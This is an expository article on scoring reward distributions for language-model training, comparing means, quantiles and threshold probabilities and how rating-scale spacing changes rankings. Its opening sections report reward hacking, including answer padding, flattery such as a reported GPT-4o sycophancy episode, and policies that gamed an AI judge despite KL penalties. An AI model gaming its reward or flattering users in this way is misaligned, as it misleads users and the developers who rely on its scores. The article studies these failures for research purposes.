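# Optimizing means, quantiles or tail probabilities of uncertain reward distributions

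## Reward distributions and four ways to score them

A reward distribution gives the probability of each reward that a policy may receive. A chatbot that answers the same question a hundred times may earn good ratings for most of its answers and terrible ones for a few. Training needs a single number to maximize, so someone has to choose a functional, a rule that turns the whole distribution into one number. The usual choice is the mean, or expected reward. Other candidates are the median, a lower quantile (roughly, a level that the reward falls below no more than, say, 10% of the time) and the probability of reaching a rating chosen as acceptable. In economics, Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied quantiles and threshold probabilities as alternatives to expected utility for modeling rational choice.

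### Policies, rewards and reward hacking

A policy is a rule for acting. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, defines it as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is usually a prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy is the model itself, which samples a response at random. A reward is a number that scores the result. In a video game the environment supplies the reward, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers collect human judgements of responses, train a reward model to predict them, and adjust the policy to raise the predicted reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

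The standard reward model learns from pairs of responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the probabilities, and no particular score means "good enough". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to setting a trusted acceptance threshold and proposes a reward model that outputs a probability for each rating in a finite ordered set. Such a model gives a reward distribution directly, even for a single response.

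Every reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what its developers want. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy used in training, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors, without improving the quality it is meant to measure. The survey's definition is a little stricter and requires the true reward to fall. Common examples are padding answers, which works when raters mistake length for thoroughness, and flattery. Lambert recalls that after an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful".

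The customary defence is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The objective becomes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and it grows large when the new policy often produces responses that the reference would almost never produce. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly: it gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). One extra point of reward therefore multiplies a response's odds against another by e^(1/β), which is about 7.4 when β is 0.5. The numerical size of a gap between two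 ratings feeds straight into behaviour.

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 use such a penalty, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent systems that omit it. The penalty also doesn't always prevent reward hacking. In one experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained policies against an AI judge that graded without reasoning first, using penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. This raises the question of whether replacing the other part of the objective, the expectation E, could help prevent reward hacking.

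### Where the randomness comes from

Replacing the expectation requires first deciding what it is taken over. A reward can be uncertain for at least four reasons, and "the 10% quantile" means something different for each.

When a policy answers one prompt many times, the rewards form a distribution whose randomness comes from the policy's own outputs. The 0.1-quantile is a reward level that at least nine answers in ten reach. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of distribution in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. For each prompt, they average the reward over the worst α share of the responses the policy might give, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and then average the results over prompts. The reward they use already includes the KL term for each response.

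Even a single response has a distribution of rewards when many people rate it. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) gives an example in which five annotators rate one item 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, so the rating distribution is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0). Its 0.1-quantile is 0, the harshest annotator's rating. Real disagreement can be much wider. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined repeated ratings of the same responses in HelpSteer2, a public dataset that also uses a 0–4 scale. They found that 43.49% of the responses had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, and 24.34% had both low and high ones. An average of 2 for such a response may not match any annotator's opinion.

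Choosing a low quantile across outputs expresses dislike of risk, while choosing one across raters expresses dislike of inequality. In *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, Manski and Mullahy (2026) draw a similar distinction for public policy, between risk across possible states of the world and inequality across members of a population. The mathematics is much the same in both cases. A developer who maximizes the 0.1-quantile across raters favors the least satisfied people, even if the response is not random.

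Uncertainty about a response's true reward is different from disagreement among raters. Even if all raters agree about a response, the reward model's prediction could be badly off if its training data contained nothing similar. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to measure this uncertainty. A common one is to train an ensemble of reward predictors, use their average score as the estimate, and subtract or add a multiple of their standard deviation to get a lower and an upper bound. Here a 10% quantile is a pessimistic guess at one fixed but unknown number. More training data should shrink this uncertainty, whereas more raters would only measure their disagreement more precisely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore computes the spread across the ensemble separately from the spread across the human annotations.

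Prompts vary too. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the loss on a single case from the risk over a population of user queries, where "risk" may be a mean, a median or some other quantile. In its example, an organization wants to be 95% sure that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's generations have a toxicity score below 0.05. The 92.5% is a quantile level over users' queries and the responses to them. The 95% refers to the random sampling of the validation data, another source of randomness that is unrelated to how toxic the chatbot is.

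Mixing up these sources changes the answer. Suppose one policy always earns a 4 on 80% of prompts and a 1 on the other 20%. A second policy has an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 1 on every prompt. If we pool all prompts and responses, both policies have the same reward distribution, with a 0.1-quantile of 1. But if we take the 0.1-quantile for each prompt and then average, as Liu and colleagues do with CVaR, the first policy scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 and the second scores 1. The mean is 3.4 for both policies under either method. As Manski notes, expectations obey a law of iteration that quantiles lack, so anyone who reports a quantile has to say which distribution they took it over.

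### From a distribution to a number

Let R be the reward and let F be its cumulative distribution function, so F(t) = P(R ≤ t) is the probability of getting t or less. F fully determines the distribution, and each functional maps F to one number.

The mean is the sum of each reward times its probability. The quantile at level α, for α between 0 and 1, is the smallest outcome t for which F(t) ≥ α, and the median is the quantile at α = 0.5. On a rating scale, a quantile can be found by adding up probabilities from the worst category until the total reaches α. The quantile is the category where this happens, so it is always one of the actual ratings. The acceptance probability is P(R ≥ c), where c is the lowest acceptable category. Manski calls this type of functional utility mass and defines it as 1 − F(τ), the probability of an outcome strictly better than a cutoff τ. With whole-number ratings,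 the probability of "3 or better" is the utility mass above 2.

Sometimes no choice among functionals is necessary. One distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every threshold, and a strictly higher probability for some threshold. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, cite two older theorems that restate the condition. A dominant distribution has at least as high a mean under every increasing transformation of the outcomes, and at least as high a quantile at every level. The mean, quantiles and acceptance probabilities therefore never rank a dominant policy below the one it dominates, and they can give opposite rankings only when neither policy dominates.

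The functionals also require different kinds of scale. The quantile and the acceptance probability use only the order of the categories, so an ordinal scale is enough. The mean needs an interval scale, on which the gaps between values are meaningful too. Manski and Mullahy describe this requirement as health economists state it for their measure of quality of life, where a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 should be worth as much as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8. Averaging ratings of 1 to 5 also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal in worth to the step from 4 to 5, although raters who choose among labelled boxes usually haven't agreed that the steps are equal.

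### Three policies

A small example shows how far apart the functionals can come. Ratings run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and 3 is the lowest acceptable rating. To keep the source of randomness plain, there is one prompt, each possible response has one settled rating, and chance enters only through the policy's choice of response. Three policies have these distributions:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
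|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Probability of a 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Probability of a 3 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Probability of a 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Probability of a 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Mean** | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.73 |
| **Median** | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **0.1-quantile** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Probability of 3 or better** | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| **Probability of 4 or better** | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

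Policy A is consistently mediocre. Policy B is the only one that can score a 5, but it is also the most likely to score a 1. Policy C gives a good answer 91% of the time and the worst possible answer otherwise.

The mean for A is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.65 + 4 × 0.30 = 3.25, and the other means are calculated the same way. The 0.1-quantile is the lowest rating at which the cumulative probability reaches 0.1. For A, the cumulative probability is 0.05 at rating 2 and 0.70 at rating 3, so the 0.1-quantile is 3. For B, it is already 0.20 at rating 1, so the quantile is 1. For C, it is 0.09 at ratings 1 through 3 and passes 0.1 at rating 4, so the quantile is 4.

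No policy dominates another. A has the best chance of avoiding a 1 and of reaching a 3, C has the best chance of reaching a 4, and only B can reach a 5. The ranking therefore depends on the functional. The mean ranks C first, then B, then A. The median ties B with C and puts A last. The 0.1-quantile ranks C first, then A, then B. The 0.8-quantile puts B first, at 5 against 4 for the other two. Maximizing the probability of a 3 or better selects A, but raising the threshold to 4 puts A last.

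None of this shows that one functional is right. A developer who wants to avoid the worst answers has reason to choose a different functional from one who hopes for brilliant answers. However, two easily confused tests apply to all of the functionals.

One property of a score is ordinal invariance, which means that its ranking of policies stays the same under any relabelling of the outcomes that keeps their order. The numbers 1 to 5 are a convention, and so is the category spacing (the gaps between adjacent numbers). If relabelling the outcomes as 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 can change a ranking by the mean, then that ranking depends partly on the convention.

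The other test is whether a functional reduces the incentive to hack the reward. Suppose the rating system mistakenly gives a 4 to flattering answers that deserve a 2. A policy that learns to flatter will shift probability from 2 to 4 in its measured distribution. The measured mean and the measured probability of a 3 or better will both rise, and the median and the 0.1-quantile may rise too if enough probability moves. None of these functionals is defined in terms of true quality, and any order-preserving relabelling gives mistaken and correct 4s the same new value. An objective's invariance can be settled mathematically, but its resistance to hacking also depends on where the errors in the reward lie and how easily a policy can reach them.

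## Why expected reward depends on category spacing

A policy's average rating depends on the probability of each category under that policy and on the number someone chose for each category. Separating the two algebraically shows when the choice of numbers determines which policy has the highest average.

### The mean as a weighted sum of tail probabilities

Take K ordered categories with labels v₁ < v₂ < … < v_K, and write g_k = v_{k+1} − v_k for the gap between category k and the next one up. The label of any category is the lowest label plus all the gaps below it. A response therefore earns the gap g_k exactly when it reaches category k + 1 or better. Averaging over responses turns "reaches" into a probability:

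E[v(R)] = v₁ + g₁·P(R ≥ 2) + g₂·P(R ≥ 3) + … + g_{K−1}·P(R ≥ K),

where R is the response's category, counted from the bottom. On a scale of 1 to 5 every gap is 1, so policy B from the earlier example has a mean of 1 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 3.55, as before.

The mean is thus a weighted sum of the acceptance probabilities at every possible threshold, and the gaps are the weights. The lowest label cancels when we compare two policies, and multiplying all the gaps by the same positive number changes no ranking. Only the ratios between gaps matter, which leaves three free numbers on a five-point scale. (With a KL penalty the overall size matters as well, because doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β.)

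Policy A reaches categories 2, 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities 1, 0.95, 0.30 and 0. For B these are 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40. Subtracting gives

mean of A − mean of B = 0.20g₁ + 0.20g₂ − 0.30g₃ − 0.40g₄.

A does better at the two lower steps and B at the two upper ones. With equal gaps of 1, A's expected reward is 0.30 lower than B's. But a developer who thinks that falling from a 2 to a 1 is six times as bad as falling from a 5 to a 4 might use the labels 0, 6, 8, 9, 10. The category order, the responses and the probabilities stay the same, but A moves from last place to first.

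| Labels | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.73 | C, B, A |
| 0, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 8.20 | 7.30 | 8.19 | A, C, B |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 3.25 | 5.55 | 3.73 | B, C, A |

Each of the three policies comes first under one of these labellings.

### When a ranking survives every spacing

If policy P first-order stochastically dominates policy Q, then P has the higher mean under any spacing that keeps the categories in the same order. Let d_k be P's probability of reaching category k + 1 minus Q's. By the identity, P's mean minus Q's is g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + g_{K−1}d_{K−1}. Because P dominates Q, no d_k is negative and at least one is positive. Every gap g_k is positive, so the sum is positive.

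Conversely, if P has the higher mean under every spacing, then P dominates Q. Suppose some d_j were negative. If we set g_j = M and every other gap to 1, the difference in means is M·d_j plus a fixed number, which is negative for large enough M. That contradicts the assumption, so no d_j is negative. They can't all be zero either, because then the means would be equal, so P dominates Q.

The proof also shows how to find a reversal. If the upper three gaps stay at 1 and the lowest gap, g₁, widens, A's expected reward minus B's is 0.20g₁ − 0.50, so A overtakes B once the lowest gap is more than 2.5 times each of the others.

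Spacing matters when training forces a trade-off, such as between fewer terrible answers and more brilliant ones. Limited ability and the KL penalty both create such trade-offs. A policy that always earned a 5 would dominate every policy that sometimes didn't, whatever the spacing.

### The same problem in survey research

S. S. Stevens, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), classified scales by the transformations that preserve their meaning. According to Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Stevens allowed any order-preserving transformation of an ordinal scale, but on an interval scale only adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one. In 1951 he added that a statistic suits a type of scale if its meaning survives every transformation allowed there. Strictly applied, this rule forbids averaging 1-to-5 ratings.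 But Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal scales had "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results.

The dispute has been sharpest among economists who study happiness. They compare group averages from surveys that ask people whether they are, say, very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argued that without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, such data almost never reveal which of two groups is happier on average, because the conditions for ranking them are so strong that they are unlikely ever to hold.

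The usual remedy is to assume that each group's underlying happiness H is normally distributed and estimate its mean μ and variance σ², but the problem remains because the scale of H is also a convention. Suppose group 1 has the higher mean and group 2 the larger variance. If we measure happiness as exp(cH), which increases with H for any positive c, a group's average is exp(cμ + c²σ²/2). Group 2 then has the higher average once c exceeds 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²). If group 1 has the larger variance instead, the increasing function −exp(−cH) reverses the ranking for large enough c. One of these two transformations can therefore reverse the ranking unless the variances are exactly equal.

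Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research, using transformations they considered plausible. A companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, lists the findings in question, including the U-shaped relation between happiness and age, the effects of marriage and children, and the apparent decline in women's happiness.

The replies mostly accept the mathematics but dispute its practical importance. In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) presented evidence that people use response scales roughly linearly. In German panel data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables. They also traced reversals to variables whose effects differ across the distribution of happiness. A and B show the same pattern, since switching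 from B to A helps at the bottom of the scale and hurts at the top.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked how uneven the spacing must be to overturn a result. Their index of unevenness is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest standard deviation possible. It is 0 for equal gaps and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale. For two groups, or two policies, the smallest value at which the means tie is

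|difference in means| / [(v_K − v₁) · √((K − 2)V)],

where the difference and the labels come from the original equal spacing and V is the variance of the differences d_k. (The formula holds as long as the gaps it implies are all positive, as they are for A, B and C.) For A and B, V is about 0.077 and the index is 0.16. The two policies tie when the labels are about 1, 2.27, 3.54, 4.32 and 5, which doesn't look like an exotic scale. C's lead over B is more fragile and disappears at 0.10, while C's lead over A lasts until 0.24. The labels 0, 6, 8, 9, 10 are much more uneven, at 0.48.

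To find out what values are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then arranged sliders on a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. The average index was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the corrections applied, and about 36% of those who passed the checks said they had meant the steps to be equal. In another test, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it. The spacing between the average reported heights at each rating gave an index of about 0.14. By this standard, ordinary unevenness is enough to swap B with C, and possibly A with B. However, raters of chatbot answers may use their scales differently from people judging their own lives.

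The same paper re-ran the analyses of 73 published articles, with 28,522 estimated effects. About 60% of these effects could change sign under some increasing relabelling, but only about 25% did so within the realistic range. Among the effects that the articles' conclusions rested on, those statistically significant at the 5% level almost never changed sign within that range. This supports averaging fairly well when the question is whether an effect is positive or negative.

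Relative sizes were much less robust. For example, the implied trade-off between unemployment and income varied widely even under mild changes in spacing. Training a policy is more like estimating that trade-off than estimating a sign, because the sizes of the reward gaps shape the trained policy. A labelling that gets every sign right can therefore still produce the wrong balance of behaviour.

### The case for the mean

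Many statisticians rejected Stevens's rule. Velleman and Wilkinson argue that forbidding statistics by scale type fails in practice, because researchers have often learned useful things from averages the rule prohibits. They quote Louis Guttman's reply to people who ask which operations are permitted: "What is required is a loss function to be minimized." In other words, an analyst should state how bad each kind of error is before choosing a statistic.

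The gaps between reward categories can express a substantive judgement about harm. Suppose a 1 means dangerous medical advice, a 2 means a useless answer, and a 4 and a 5 are both good answers that differ in polish. The steps between these categories are clearly unequal. With the values 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10 for the five categories, one answer that falls from a 2 to a 1 cancels out six that rise from a 4 to a 5. A developer who holds this judgement will want the objective to reflect it, but an objective that uses only the order of the categories discards it.

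Expected utility theory explains where such numbers could come from. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern imposed four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles. The person can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons are transitive. If one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is as good as the second (continuity). If one gamble is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third gamble (independence). They proved that a person who meets these conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, so the ratios between differences in utility are determined by the person's preferences.

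The theory also suggests a way to measure the gaps. Suppose the worst category, 1, has a utility of 0 and the best, 5, has a utility of 1. If a gamble gives a 5 with probability p and a 1 otherwise, the utility of a 2 is the value of p that makes the gamble exactly as good as a certain 2. That value is 25% if the categories are equally spaced and 60% if their labels are 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10. A developer who prefers a certain 2 to a coin flip between a 5 and a 1 is rejecting equal spacing, because the gap between 1 and 2 must then cover more than half of the scale.

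Failing ordinal invariance is not a defect of expected utility, because changing the gaps between categories changes the preferences, and the ranking should change with them. Relabeling the categories 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10 while keeping their old utilities would change nothing. The narrower objection to averaging ratings is that developers often use 1 to 5 without having asked anyone whether those numbers are utilities. The axioms guarantee that a coherent chooser has some utility function, but not that it matches the numbers on a form.

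### Estimating cutpoints from graded feedback

Graded comparisons, in which annotators report how much better one response is as well as which one they prefer, may offer a better basis for spacing categories than the default of equal spacing. Developers have usually turned these grades into numbers by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring score differences of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for responses marked significantly better, better, slightly better and negligibly better. HelpSteer2 instead multiplied the training loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the grade. A third method converts the grades into assumed probabilities, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, that the preferred response is better.

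*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ordinal regression to learn the boundaries between the grades. Ordinal regression is a standard statistical technique that treats ordered categories as intervals on a hidden continuous scale. The annotator compares two responses, y and y′, and picks one of seven levels from −3 (y is significantly worse) to +3 (y is significantly better), so six cutpoints divide the scale into seven intervals. The position on this scale is the difference in reward, s = r(x, y) − r(x, y′), plus logistic noise, and the annotator picks the level whose interval contains it. The probability that the position is below a cutpoint ζ is therefore σ(ζ − s), and the probability of a given level is the difference between the values of this function at the two ends of its interval.

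Suppose the cutpoints are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the reward difference is 2. The chance of the highest level is 1 − σ(3 − 2), or about 27%. The chance of the second-highest is σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.5 − 2), or about 35%. Training adjusts the reward model and the cutpoints together to maximize the probability of the levels annotators chose. If annotators express the same strength of preference whichever response comes first, the cutpoints must be symmetric around zero, which leaves three to learn.

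Afsharrad and colleagues compared six methods by training three base models on each of two datasets and testing them on two benchmarks. Symmetric ordinal regression had the highest overall score in seven of the twelve combinations. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The corresponding figures for the best hand-set method, with cutpoints fitted afterwards, were 16.1% and 48.7%. The learned cutpoints also compensated for systematic errors in the labels. When the researchers shifted training labels by one level, the average benchmark score hardly changed, even when they shifted every label.

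When an ordinary Bradley–Terry model made mistakes, it scored the wrong response higher by 3.827 points on average, compared with 0.501 for the ordinal model. But the models have separate scales, so a point on one need not equal a point on the other. Some of the apparent improvement may come from the ordinal model's more compressed scale.

The hidden scale rests on the assumptions that a single number captures quality, that the noise has the same logistic shape and spread for every pair, and that all annotators share the same cutpoints. The data may also fail to determine the scale's unit. Afsharrad and colleagues proved that if a model places every training comparison in the correct interval, multiplying all its scores and cutpoints by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. They keep the solution finite by penalizing large cutpoints, and the strength of that penalty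 helps set the unit.

The highest level begins at the last cutpoint and has no upper limit, so the cutpoints alone don't determine how large a "significantly better" difference is. Similarly, ordinal regression could place the boundary between 1 and 2 on a rating scale, but the distance from that boundary down to a typical 1, which is often what a developer most wants to know, would depend on the assumed noise and the rest of the model.

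Two responses are far apart on the hidden scale if annotators reliably report a strong preference between them. Comparisons constrain the scores more tightly than separate ratings would, because one response's score has to fit its comparisons with several others. However, annotators can reliably report a strong preference even when the difference in value is small. For example, they might always notice a spelling mistake but often miss a subtly dangerous dose. The fitted scale would then put a wider gap between responses that differ by the spelling mistake than between those that differ by the dangerous dose, and a policy trained to maximize the mean of r would give more weight to avoiding the spelling mistake.

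### Rating distributions from language-model judges

Many developers now use a language model as a judge to rate responses. The judge assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one, so each response has a rating distribution that reflects the judge's uncertainty. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested which functional of this distribution best predicts human preferences.

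They used four judges, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In the main experiments with separate ratings, a judge scored each of two responses from 1 to 9, and the researchers compared the scores to predict which response people preferred. A correct prediction earned 1 point, a tie half a point and a wrong prediction nothing. The test sets were 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and the 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges agreed unanimously.

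The usual practice is to take the most probable score, the mode. The mean beat it in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, prompts and datasets. Other methods tested were the median, the 1st percentile, and a "risk-averse mean", which subtracts a measure of how far scores fall below their average. The accuracies below, in percent, are for judges that gave a score without reasoning first.

| Rule | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
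|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| Median | 84.6 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| 1st percentile | 84.3 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |

The mean clearly beats the median here, but mostly because the median produces many ties. With nine possible scores, the median tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 29% for Llama. On those pairs the mean scored 70% and 67%, well above the 50% credited for a tie. When Wang and colleagues switched to a scale of 1 to 99, Llama's score on MT-Bench rose from 73.9% to 80.1% with the median, compared with 81.3% for the mean, and reached 81.5% with the 1st percentile. So a good part of the mean's advantage comes from using small differences in probability that a quantile on a coarse scale discards.

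Asking the judge to reason before scoring usually narrowed its distribution, which left less information for the mean to use. Removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama's mean on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3%, but raised the accuracy of its mode only from 69.6% to 72.2%.

These experiments support using the whole distribution to predict preferences, but they did not vary the spacing: all the means were computed with the scores 1 to 9 equally spaced. The experiments also did not include training policies on these scores, so they do not show what the different rules would do as training objectives.

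The choice of rating scale can also change the ratings themselves. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six language models to rate 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales: 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely raters could distinguish items. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores match exactly and falls when one set is consistently higher. Agreement between the average human and average model scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

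The best scale varied with the task. Agreement was highest with 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are, and with 0–10 for the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. The models' scores were also inconsistent across scales. If changing the range merely changed the units, a model's scores should match almost perfectly after conversion to a common range. They nearly did for toxicity, where the average correlation across the three scales was about 0.95. On MT-Bench the average was only 0.74, and it was 0.48 for the weakest judge.

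Respacing relabels finished ratings, so it does not change the probability of each category. Giving raters a different scale is a separate problem because it changes which ratings they choose, and no functional can undo that afterwards.

### Why predictive accuracy does not settle the spacing

When each response has a single score, standard accuracy benchmarks can't show which label spacing best predicts human preferences. They test which of two responses is better, and that depends only on the order of the scores. For example, one reward model could score five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another could score the same responses 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Both models would order every pair identically and so get the same accuracy. But a developer who averaged the first model's scores would choose B over A, and using the second model's scores would reverse the choice.

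When a judge outputs a distribution over scores for each response, the order of the mean scores can depend on the spacing between categories, so a benchmark could favor one spacing over another. It would favor the spacing that makes the judge's uncertainty most useful for predicting which response people prefer. That spacing reflects where the judge tends to be unsure, and it doesn't show how many polished answers would make up for one dangerous one.

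Afsharrad and colleagues predict the strength of preferences, which is a more demanding test because the sizes of the score differences matter. But a good fit only shows that the hidden scale reproduces the grades annotators give when they compare one response with another. The agreement scores of Li and colleagues are even weaker evidence about category spacing, because humans and models can agree perfectly that an answer deserves a 2 out of 5 regardless of whether a 2 is closer in value to a 1 or to a 3.

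To choose between A and B by their means, a developer has to know whether 0.20g₁ + 0.20g₂ is larger than 0.30g₃ + 0.40g₄. Judging responses two at a time doesn't settle this trade-off. People would have to compare gambles, or whole batches of answers with different mixes of good and bad. They might still disagree, since a hospital and a comedy writer could reasonably want different gaps between the same five categories.

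## Quantiles and invariance to relabelling

If people can't agree on the gaps between rating categories, they can use an objective that doesn't depend on those gaps. In 1986, Manski asked whether any interesting model of rational choice has this property, called ordinal invariance. One answer was to maximize a quantile.

### Manski's quantile model

A person who follows the quantile utility model picks a level α between 0 and 1, finds the α-quantile of utility under each action, and takes the action with the highest quantile. Manski saw this model and expected utility maximization as each describing one possible way to be rational, and he did not argue that the quantile model was better.

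The model's invariance follows from how a quantile responds to relabelling. Let m be a strictly increasing function that turns old labels into new ones, and let F and H be the cumulative distribution functions of the reward before and after. A response scores m(t) or less on the new scale exactly when it scores t or less on the old one, so H(m(t)) = F(t). If F first reaches α at category t, then H first reaches α at m(t). Writing Q_α for the α-quantile,

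Q_α(H) = m(Q_α(F)).

When an order-preserving function m relabels the outcomes, the new quantile is m applied to the old one. The policy that had the higher quantile therefore still has it.

Policies A and B show how quantiles differ from the mean. Here are their scores under equally spaced labels and under the labels 0, 6, 8, 9, 10.

| | A, labels 1 to 5 | B, labels 1 to 5 | A, labels 0, 6, 8, 9, 10 | B, labels 0, 6, 8, 9, 10 |
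|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.25 | 3.55 | 8.20 | 7.30 |
| 0.1-quantile | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Median | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.8-quantile | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The new labels reverse the order of the means. Each quantile is still the same category under its new label, so A still ranks higher at the 0.1-quantile and B still ranks higher at the other two.

This guarantee holds only when policies are ranked by the quantile alone, and it is easy to lose in practice. Suppose responses fall into five categories labelled 1 to 5. One policy has a 0.1-quantile of 2 on half of all prompts and 4 on the other half, while a second policy has a 0.1-quantile of 3 on every prompt. If a developer averages these quantiles over prompts, the policies tie at 3. Relabelling the categories 0, 6, 8, 9, 10 puts the second policy ahead, 8 to 7.5, while relabelling them 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 puts it behind, 3 to 3.5. Averaging makes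 the ranking depend on the gaps between labels. Taking a single quantile over the pooled prompts and responses avoids this problem. A KL penalty also makes the gaps matter, because subtracting β · KL from a quantile means deciding how much divergence from the reference policy one category is worth.

### Why only quantiles commute with relabelling

Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, gave axioms that single out the quantile, which Manski's 1986 paper had not done. Chambers proved that, among rules that assign every distribution a number on the outcome scale, only quantiles satisfy ordinal covariance, monotonicity and semicontinuity. Ordinal covariance is the property in the equation above, that for every strictly increasing continuous relabelling, the value of the relabelled distribution is the relabelled value. Monotonicity means that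 a distribution never gets a lower value than one it first-order stochastically dominates. Semicontinuity determines what happens at a boundary.

The boundary problem arises when the cumulative probability equals α exactly over a gap between outcomes. A policy that earns a 2 half the time and a 4 half the time has a median of 2 under the definition used so far, the smallest outcome at which the cumulative probability reaches 0.5. This is the left quantile. The right quantile, the point where the cumulative probability first exceeds α, is 4. Moving a little probability from the 4 to the 2 makes both quantiles 2, and moving it the other way makes both 4. Lower semicontinuity requires that the value in the borderline case not exceed the limit of the values in nearby cases, which selects 2. Upper semicontinuity selects 4. Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, note that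 left quantiles are lower semicontinuous and right quantiles upper semicontinuous. This explains why Chambers's abstract names upper semicontinuity while later authors restate the theorem with lower semicontinuity.

The theorem requires monotonicity because ordinal covariance alone allows rules that rate a dominated policy higher than the policy that dominates it. For example, suppose a rule returns a policy's best possible rating if the policy uses exactly two categories, and its worst possible rating otherwise. This rule is ordinally covariant, because a strictly increasing relabelling never changes how many categories a policy uses. But it gives a 3 to a policy that splits evenly between 1 and 3, and a 2 to a policy that splits evenly among 2, 3 and 4, even though the second policy dominates the first.

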